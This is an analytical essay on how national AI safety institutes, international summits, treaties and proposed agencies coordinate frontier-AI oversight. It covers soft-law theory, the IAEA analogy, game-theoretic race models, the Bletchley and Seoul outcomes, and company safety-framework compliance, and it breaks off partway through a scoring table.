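# National AI safety institutes and international AI summits: how they coordinate, and whether they keep pace with AI

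## What institute networks, summits, treaties and agencies can do

Governments are trying to understand and limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems together, with companies, scientists and civil society taking part. The present form of this coordination dates from November 2023, when the British government hosted the first summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. Further summits met in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027. National testing bodies do much of the technical work between summits. In November 2024 several of them founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Nothing in these arrangements is legally binding. The main dispute is whether voluntary meetings and shared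 tests can keep up with a technology that changes within months, or whether states need a treaty or an agency with its own inspectors.

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. It works mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or how well its safeguards hold. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was one of the first. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared it with its American and Japanese counterparts and found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. If UK AISI finds a dangerous capability in a model,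 it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot forbid the release. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates models and regulates the EU's AI market.

A summit declaration is a statement that governments endorse jointly. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that frontier AI poses particular risks, from deliberate misuse and from failures of control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. A company commitment is a promise by AI developers. At the Seoul summit, for example, leading AI companies pledged to publish how they would assess and contain severe risks. Both declarations and commitments are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding.

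A treaty, by contrast, creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has annexes that set detailed requirements for specific chemicals. An international agency is a standing organisation with its own staff and mandate. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Treaties and agencies often come together, because states usually need a treaty to give an agency its powers.

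### Four tasks and three models

Arguments about these institutions go astray when they treat coordination as a single job. There are at least four:

- sharing knowledge, for instance about which safeguards fail and how;
- agreeing test methods, so that a result from Tokyo means the same thing in London;
- setting rules about what developers must do, or must not release;
- verifying that each party keeps its promises, by means that do not rely on its word, and enforcing the rules when one does not.

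Sharing knowledge and agreeing on methods mainly require expertise and goodwill. Setting rules requires authority over developers. Verification requires access to models, records and computers that their owners may prefer to keep closed, and enforcement requires the power to penalize breaches. An arrangement can do one of these jobs well and contribute almost nothing to another. The table compares the three models in their typical form.

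| | Network | Treaty | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | National bodies, usually a limited group that chooses its own members | States that ratify, from two to nearly all | Member states, with a permanent staff |
| Legal force | None; memoranda and joint statements | Binding on the parties | Binding founding agreement; force of later decisions depends on it |
| Access to information | What members hold or developers volunteer | What the text obliges parties to report | What parties report, plus what the staff may collect |
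| Verification | None of its own | Anything from nothing to detailed checks | Possible by its own inspectors, if states grant the power |
| Ease of setting up and changing | Easy; officials can agree and revise | Hard; negotiation and ratification, often again for changes | Hardest to found; technical rules may be easier to revise afterwards |

Legal force and verification are in separate rows because an agreement can have one without the other. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) points out that the Genocide Convention is binding but has no formal monitoring system, while the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights relies on reports that the parties write about themselves. A binding AI treaty could likewise lack a reliable way to check who was complying.

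### Networks of national officials

The theory behind the network model predates AI policy. Slaughter (1997) argued in *The Real New World Order* that globalisation was breaking the state into its working parts, with courts, regulators and ministries dealing directly with their counterparts abroad. One of her main cases was the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, which twelve central bank governors had set up by agreement among themselves. They met four times a year and decided by consensus. Their decisions were not formally binding, yet in 1988 they adopted capital requirements for all the banks they supervised and implemented them at home.

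Regulators in other fields work in a similar way. They prefer to use memoranda of understanding, which two agencies can sign without involving a legislature. Slaughter calls such agreements self-enforcing, in the sense that each regulator can enforce its own national law better if the others do the same.

Her later book, *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004), sorts the networks by purpose. Information networks exchange knowledge and good practice, harmonisation networks align laws and standards, and enforcement networks help members apply the law against people who operate across borders. Members of all three have only soft power over one another, meaning they can inform, persuade and set an example. At home, however, the same officials have whatever hard power their own legal system gives them. Officials who were persuaded at a meeting in Basle could therefore change what banks did in a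 dozen countries.

Most AI safety institutes lack regulatory powers at home. A banking supervisor can act on what they learn at an international meeting, but the head of such an institute must first persuade a minister, a regulator or the company. The Network therefore fits the description of an information network, with some harmonisation where members align their tests. It could work as an enforcement network only if more of its members had powers like those of the EU's AI Office, or if regulators also joined.

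Networks can still have effects that outsiders easily miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trained hundreds of foreign securities regulators in its own principles and methods, and used its memoranda to encourage similar rules abroad. Slaughter reports the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's view that convergence on one model depends on how dominant a single regulator is. An AI institute with more skilled staff and better access to models than its partners could gain the same kind of influence over test methods. Slaughter also writes that the United States preferred a network to a treaty on competition law because it disagreed with important trading partners about the substance and had much to lose in multilateral negotiations. So a network can bring together states that disagree about the rules, partly because it does not require them to settle the disagreement.

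The general impact of networks is hard to establish. Slaughter concedes that she cannot support her claims about impact systematically and generalises from clusters of examples. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier (2009) called for more caution about networks. In *Coordination and Conflict*, Ahdieh (2015) reports the usual objection that regulatory networks may work where nations' interests are aligned but have little to offer in the far more common cases where nations disagree.

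Critics also complain that officials who harmonise rules among themselves bypass democratic input. Slaughter (2004) thinks this has little bearing on networks that only exchange information. That defence seems to cover most of what AI institutes do, but it weakens once a regulator adopts their shared test as a condition for selling a model, because the officials' technical choice then becomes close to a rule.

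### What soft law buys, and what it costs

States sometimes negotiate a written agreement and then declare that it does not bind them. The best-known explanation comes from the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, writing in 2000. As Ku and Diehl summarize their argument in *International Law* (2009), states choose the form of an agreement deliberately, each form has advantages and disadvantages, and hard law offers the more credible commitment. Law is fully hard when it is binding and precise and a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it. Relaxing any of these conditions makes agreement easier to reach, because governments give up less sovereignty, can proceed while they are still unsure of the facts, and can compromise more easily with states whose interests are very different.

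Guzman and Meyer distinguish hard from soft law more simply, by whether an instrument is binding, and treat soft law as a spectrum with no sharp boundary between it and ordinary politics. They add that non-binding agreements can often be concluded by lower-ranking officials who know the field, without a lengthy bureaucratic process. Soft law is also easier to revise. A state that thinks a treaty rule has become obsolete must persuade its partners to renegotiate or else break the law, whereas under soft law it can depart from the rule with milder consequences and hope that the others follow. This is attractive when states doubt that the rules they adopt today will still be desirable later, and anyone drafting a safety test for AI models should have that doubt.

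Any government can easily leave a soft-law agreement, whether because a test is out of date or because it is inconvenient. Guzman and Meyer therefore reject the common idea that soft law simply lowers a state's risk, since each state gains freedom for itself but loses assurance about the others.

Breaking any international promise, hard or soft, can still bring three penalties in their account. The offender's reputation suffers, so others trust its later promises less. Other states may also retaliate, or stop keeping their own side of the bargain. All three penalties tend to be weaker than the damages a domestic court could award. Reputation in particular deters too little where outsiders cannot observe what a party did. Without a neutral adjudicator, the injured side cannot credibly show that the other was at fault.

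States can also combine binding treaties with non-binding guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 member states when Guzman and Meyer wrote, issues non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports that spell out a binding but vague duty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could similarly contain a short legal duty to test and leave the technical details to guidance that institutes revise as models change.

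### Many partial agreements instead of one

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) disputes, for climate policy, the assumption in much of the debate that scattered arrangements are a poor substitute for one comprehensive regime. It describes a regime complex, a set of linked narrow regimes with no overall hierarchy, and expects one wherever the most powerful states do not share similar interests across the whole field. AI coordination looks much the same, with summits, the Network, company commitments, European regulation and United Nations discussions side by side and nobody in charge of the whole.

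Keohane and Victor defend the regime complex because it is flexible across issues and adaptable over time. Different groups of states can move at different speeds, and several approaches can run in parallel until experience shows which ones work. A single regime is harder to correct. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries that could take part in the carbon markets, but the procedures kept it out even though its entry would have served the agreement's purpose. They argue for comparing the existing complex with a comprehensive regime that states might actually accept, which will usually be weaker than the one its advocates have in mind.

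Keohane and Victor see risks in fragmentation, since overlapping bodies can block one another and states can choose whichever forum demands least. They propose six tests for a set of institutions: whether the parts fit together, whether those in charge are accountable, whether the rules work and are followed, whether the rules are clear, whether the arrangement can last, and whether it agrees with scientific knowledge and can change with it. The climate institutions of the Kyoto era scored badly on all six. In AI, testing institutes can contribute most to the last test, by keeping rules in line with the science. Any declaration that states a shared concern without saying what signatories must do is weak on clarity.

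### A coordination game and a race

Whether soft arrangements are enough depends a good deal on the problem. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised scholars' habit of treating every cooperation problem as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Some problems are quite different. The following illustration uses invented numbers, where a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

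Suppose first that two states must each choose a method for testing models. If they choose the same method, each gets a payoff of 3, because they can use each other's results. If they choose different methods, each gets 1. Once both have settled on a method, a state that switches alone drops from 3 to 1, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. The states only need some way to settle on a method, which a network is well suited to provide. They are still likely to haggle if each prefers its own method. Guzman and Meyer compare this to choosing a host for the Olympic Games, where several countries want the event but none stages a rival one after the decision.

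Now suppose the same two states must each decide whether to hold back a risky line of development or race ahead with it. Each cell gives the first state's outcome, then the second's.

| | Second state restrains | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives a state 4 instead of 3 if the other side shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side races. Both states therefore race and end up with 2, although both would get 3 if they both showed restraint. A joint declaration in favour of restraint does not change these numbers, so each state still does better by racing.

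A penalty for racing can change these payoffs. Let *p* be the chance that others detect a state that races, and *F* the penalty it then suffers, in the same units as the payoffs. If its partner restrains, racing is worth 4 − *pF* on average and restraint is worth 3. If its partner races, the values are 2 − *pF* and 1. In both cases, restraint is the better choice only if *pF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, others must detect more than one breach in four. With a penalty of 1.5, they must detect more than two in three. With a penalty below 1, even certain detection is not enough.

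A network can raise *p* somewhat. Shared methods help its members recognise a dangerous capability, and joint results are harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another. But the members can test only the models they can access, and a state or company that intends to cheat is unlikely to hand over the evidence. A network has no right of entry and cannot compel anyone to disclose a hidden training run.

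An institute network can add to the penalty, *F*, through a loss of reputation among colleagues and perhaps exclusion from the exchange of results. Those losses matter to officials, though probably less to a government that believes it is winning a race. Only states can impose fines, export restrictions and orders to stop. A treaty can raise *F*, because breaking a legal promise has worse consequences than breaking a political one, but it does little to raise the chance of detection, *p*, unless the parties write verification into it. An agency with inspectors mainly raises *p*, and it too depends on states for most of the penalty.

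Restraint is possible without a central enforcer through what Keohane and Victor call small-group reciprocity, in which a few identifiable players watch one another and answer a breach in kind. In the race above, if a state were caught cheating, its partner would race too, and the cheater would get 2 instead of 3 in each later round. If the partner has an even chance of catching it, that response must last more than two rounds to deter a single breach (ignoring any preference for early gains over late ones). Moving in small steps, each conditional on the partner's last one, also helps because it reduces what a state can gain by cheating once.

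The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Guzman and Meyer recount that both countries still observed its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did too. Each could count the other's missile launchers by satellite. Satellites can also find data centres, but they cannot show what the computers inside are training.

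## 2023: proposals for an agency or a treaty, and the Bletchley summit

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, prominent figures in AI began asking for international oversight of their field. On 22 May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI systems would surpass experts in most domains within ten years. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the projects that might produce such systems.

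The new authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Projects below that threshold would need no licence or audit. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Altman and his co-authors hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries to implement it after that. They judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable with those of other internet technologies, so the authority would not have overseen the products OpenAI was then selling.

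The idea reached the United Nations within weeks. On 12 June, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, as China Daily reported in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Only member states can create such a body, according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). But Guterres could appoint advisers, and he announced a high-level advisory body on AI.

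### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's best-known inspections are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which all but five of the parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state that makes this promise must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.

The agency then checks the declaration by material accounting, which means comparing how much material a plant should have with how much inspectors measure. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, they have to work out whether measurement error can explain the missing 2 kg. The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could build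 a bomb.

Inspectors check the plant's records by weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and installing cameras that record between visits. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) cite Hans Blix, a former head of the agency, who compared its work to the regular inspection of lifts. Fewer passengers would be reassured if the building's owner inspected the lift himself.

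If the agency's 35-state board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes this. Trager and colleagues call this step highly politicised and think AI would need faster responses.

Iraq and North Korea show the limits of the IAEA's system. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider information from national intelligence services, because accounting for declared plutonium cannot reveal an undeclared plant. North Korea expelled inspectors and left the agency in 1994, as Quartz noted in its coverage of OpenAI's proposal. Inspectors had already found that the country's plutonium declaration did not match their samples, but the penalty did not work. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American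 think tank, argued in June 2023 that the IAEA model had already failed. That seems too strong for an agency that caught North Korea, but an AI inspectorate would depend on the same Security Council, or on a better means of enforcement that nobody had yet designed.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and stealing either leaves the owner with less. Trager and colleagues list the three main inputs to AI as algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are information, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals. Computing power comes from specialised chips, and only one party can hold a given chip at a time.

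An agency could therefore account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring an ownership registry that gives every chip its own identity number. The agency would then know who was able to train a very large model, but much less about what they were doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one for customers.

The account would also become less useful over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. An agency that watched only the largest owners of chips would have to keep lowering its threshold and watching more owners.

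The comparison fails most clearly once a model exists. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, which a thief can copy without creating the shortfall that would reveal a theft from the plutonium plant. Trager and colleagues write that determined states, and potentially others, can steal AI systems this way. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating it, so the thief could use it without owning enough chips to attract attention.

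| | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Inspectors can weigh and sample it | Inspectors can count units | Inspectors can count only the copies they know about |
| After a theft | Material is missing | Chips are missing | Nothing is missing |
| What possession reveals | A good deal, as civilian uses are few | Little, as ordinary uses are many | Little until someone tests the model |

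The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers all wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb, and the treaty's inspections verify only the declarations of states that don't have it. An AI inspectorate would most need to inspect the most advanced developers. Its staff would have to learn a good deal about how those developers build their systems, which the companies and their home governments want to keep from rivals. Trager and colleagues note a widespread belief that states with less advanced nuclear industries used the IAEA to pick up technological secrets, and they expect the same temptation in AI.

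### Four institutional models

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that an international body might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and sorted them into four possible institutions. They did not claim that this was the best way to divide the work. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One of them, Duncan Snidal, co-wrote the best-known theory of why states choose soft law.

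A *Commission on Frontier AI*, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), would bring experts together to establish what they can agree on about AI's opportunities and risks. But the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 states, who drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and far less research existed on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also pressure the experts to serve national interests. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that a politically broad commission could build a scientific consensus, and suggest that the pace of change may call for less formal and less authoritative panels.

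An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, but states find stricter monitoring harder to agree on. The standards would also have to keep up with fast-changing technology. International standard-setting is slow, while models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could handle urgent risks at first, but warn that the group may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

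A *Frontier AI Collaborative*, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop advanced AI or buy access to it, and share it with countries the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, which does something similar for vaccines. Access could also be a reward for states that accepted common rules. But general-purpose systems are useful and dangerous for the same reasons, so spreading the benefits might also spread the risks. Countries without the necessary infrastructure and training might also gain little from access.

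An *AI Safety Project* would gather leading researchers in one well-equipped institution, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. It could work only if companies let outsiders study their models, and the companies would worry about leaks. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many tests through the same interface that customers use, but studying a model's internal mechanisms requires its weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

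None of the four could itself punish a state that ignored it. Ho and colleagues mention import restrictions as one possible remedy, and Trager and colleagues based a proposal on them the following month.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would leave the supervision of companies to national regulators and check whether those regulators did their job. It would work as follows:

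1. A founding group of states agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI. In a short summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, say that a few major players might be enough to begin with.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them. Small states can ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.
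3. The IAIO audits the state. It looks at the law and at whether the regulator can reliably enforce it, and certifies the jurisdiction if both are good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.
5. In the strongest version, a state must adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate.

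Step 5 addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that punishing an offender usually hurts the punisher too, so each state would rather leave it to the others. If a state loses its own certificate by continuing to trade with an offender, punishment becomes the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it.

Trager and colleagues sketch one form the standards could take, a licensing system that covers AI companies, models whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The last two thresholds are reasonably consistent. If a good chip of 2023 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a rough assumption), 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed for the same capability to a tenth, 100 chips could produce an equally capable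 model in the same time, and neither the model nor the data centre would need a licence. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to adjust the figures. Data centres would also have to report who was training frontier models, partly to catch companies that split a run between several smaller sites.

Civil aviation already works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also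 improved enormously in that time, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the audits contributed.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls, provides a closer test of whether states respond to this kind of pressure. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to assess whether money laundering declined.

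The effect of the trade restrictions depends on which states join. In the two-state race, a penalty *F* deters a breach only if *pF* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance of detection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing the entire world market for AI products would cost a state 5, that certified states make up a share *s* of this market, and that an audit has an even chance of exposing lax regulation. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × 5*s*, which exceeds 1 only if certified states make up more than 40% of the market. A scheme without the United States, China or the EU might not reach that share, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, many others could follow.

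Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Trade law allows restrictions for safety and security, but states might have to show the World Trade Organization that no less restrictive measure would work. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

The plan did not require a treaty, because each state would act under its own trade and safety laws. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use the coming AI summit to set milestones and to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. There was a precedent for such speed in 1944, when 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO.

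### The Bletchley summit

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw Britain's invitation to China, arguing that Beijing regarded AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak had defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, saying that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. According to the Chair's Summary, many participants agreed that the risks required cooperation beyond the usual groupings, including with those with different views and interests.

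China, the United States, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria were among the 28 countries that, with the EU, endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, each according to its national circumstances. They also said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

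Getting the United States and China to endorse the same text on catastrophic risk was an achievement, but it required a text with very few commitments that a government could break. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, and the signatories set no capability threshold and no deadline apart from a plan to meet again in 2024.

The agreement on testing was more concrete and had fewer parties. On the second day, some countries and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for governments to test the next generation of models before release. China was not among them. The companies promised to support independent evaluation of their next models, and the governments promised to develop the capacity for it, depending on their circumstances. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week later, describes tests both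 before and after release. The agreement gave nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

Britain had also used the approaching summit to pressure companies. In the week before it, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies in response to a British government paper on good practice. At the summit, Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute, and the participating countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person meeting a year later.

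### Why governments chose a summit and institutes

In the same speech of 26 October, Sunak argued that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He added that the companies building the models were also the only ones testing them, and that nobody should rely on companies to assess their own work. Both points supported creating an institute, which a government could set up with its own money and staff, without any other country's permission.

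The Chair's Summary supports the first part of this argument. Participants described the existing understanding of frontier AI as fragmented and incomplete, and agreed that common, scientifically measurable safety standards still had to be set, so an inspectorate would have had few agreed standards to apply. But Trager and colleagues had already thought that states could agree on an organisation's structure before agreeing on the content of its standards. Ho and colleagues added that some dangers may call for international action before they materialise. The limited understanding of frontier AI was a good reason to postpone detailed rules, but a weaker reason to postpone talks about who would eventually write and enforce them.

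Divided interests probably mattered more. Trager and colleagues saw much less common ground among the great powers on AI than on nuclear weapons or aviation, and the governments at Bletchley wanted AI's economic benefits as well as protection from it. In their declaration, they called for proportionate, "pro-innovation" regulation. A declaration let them record their agreement on the risks and leave the rest for later. The outcome also matched OpenAI's proposal in May that voluntary steps by companies come first.

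Some participants wanted to go further and suggested that governments might treat certain models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. A model would then have to pass a series of checks before deployment. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to limit how often a system may fail. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The hosts listed these ideas for discussion at future summits.

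Much of the public criticism concerned who attended the summit and what they discussed. Shortly before it began, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They objected that a few large companies dominated the event while the workers and communities most affected by AI were largely absent, and that the focus on speculative future risks drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Some participants raised similar concerns at the summit, describing disinformation, bias and inequality as urgent threats to democracy and human rights.

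The hosts replied that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing ones. They also pointed to earlier discussions with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and to feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders. The first reply is correct, but the summit's main products, the testing plan and the scientific report, dealt with frontier AI. Being consulted beforehand was also a weaker form of participation than attending, particularly when the companies were present for the session on how governments would test their models.

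## The company commitments made at Seoul, and how far they were kept

Seven companies published their safety policies before the Bletchley summit because the British government pressed them to. At the next summit, in Seoul, the hosts persuaded 16 companies to accept a common list of promises and a deadline for showing how they would keep them.

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met virtually on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation between safety institutes (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then set a goal of developing shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. China did not join them (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees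 further developments in international governance of frontier AI*).

The companies' agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, did include a Chinese developer. The UK government's launch press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI), Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later. MLex (2025) reported that Britain was still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

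### What the companies promised

The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy of the eight-paragraph text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). As an example of how the commitments apply, suppose a company fears that its next model could help untrained people make a biological weapon.

Under the first paragraph, the company must assess this risk before it releases the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must then set a threshold at which the risk becomes intolerable unless safeguards reduce it. It should explain how it chose the threshold, give examples of situations that would cross it, and monitor how close its models are. It must also describe its safeguards, including how it will protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.

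The fourth paragraph is the strictest. A company may keep developing and deploying a model that reaches the threshold only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below it. If no safeguards can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining paragraphs cover improving these methods, assigning responsibility and resources within the company, and telling the public how it is carrying out the promises. A company may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information, but should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

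Each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Governments may advise on the threshold, but the commitments set no upper limit on the risk a company may tolerate. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, as long as they published their reasons.

### A deadline in place of enforcement

The Commitments set no penalties, and no organisation was responsible for checking whether companies kept them. Instead, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, less than nine months later, showing how they were meeting the other commitments.

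A similar American scheme had even less oversight. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that companies made public promises to the White House in 2023, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept them.

Anyone can check a company's website for a published framework, and the summit gave ministers, journalists and rivals a date on which to look. In the notation of the two-state race, the chance of detection, *p*, was close to 1 for a company that published nothing, although the penalty, *F*, was only embarrassment. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But outsiders could not see whether a company followed its framework internally, so *p* remained low for that promise.

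### Who published a framework

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish safety frameworks. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. By early 2025 there were 11, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. One of the 11, from xAI, was a draft. The index doesn't give publication dates, so probably 11 companies or slightly fewer met the deadline.

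The number of companies with a published policy then almost stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 in December 2025, after NVIDIA had published its own. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no such policy, although Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said at the launch that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" with other companies in Paris. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

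*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had not published one either. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other leading Chinese developers, never signed the Commitments.

METR also compared what the 12 frameworks contained. Its categories roughly match the Seoul promises.

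| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |

Only six companies had thresholds as well as conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So a year and a half after Seoul, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the central promises of the Commitments into a published framework.

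### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

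Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. The table gives the results for the four equally weighted parts of the assessment.

| Part | What the graders looked for | Median | Best provisions combined |
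|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, models of how harm could occur | 16% | 47% |
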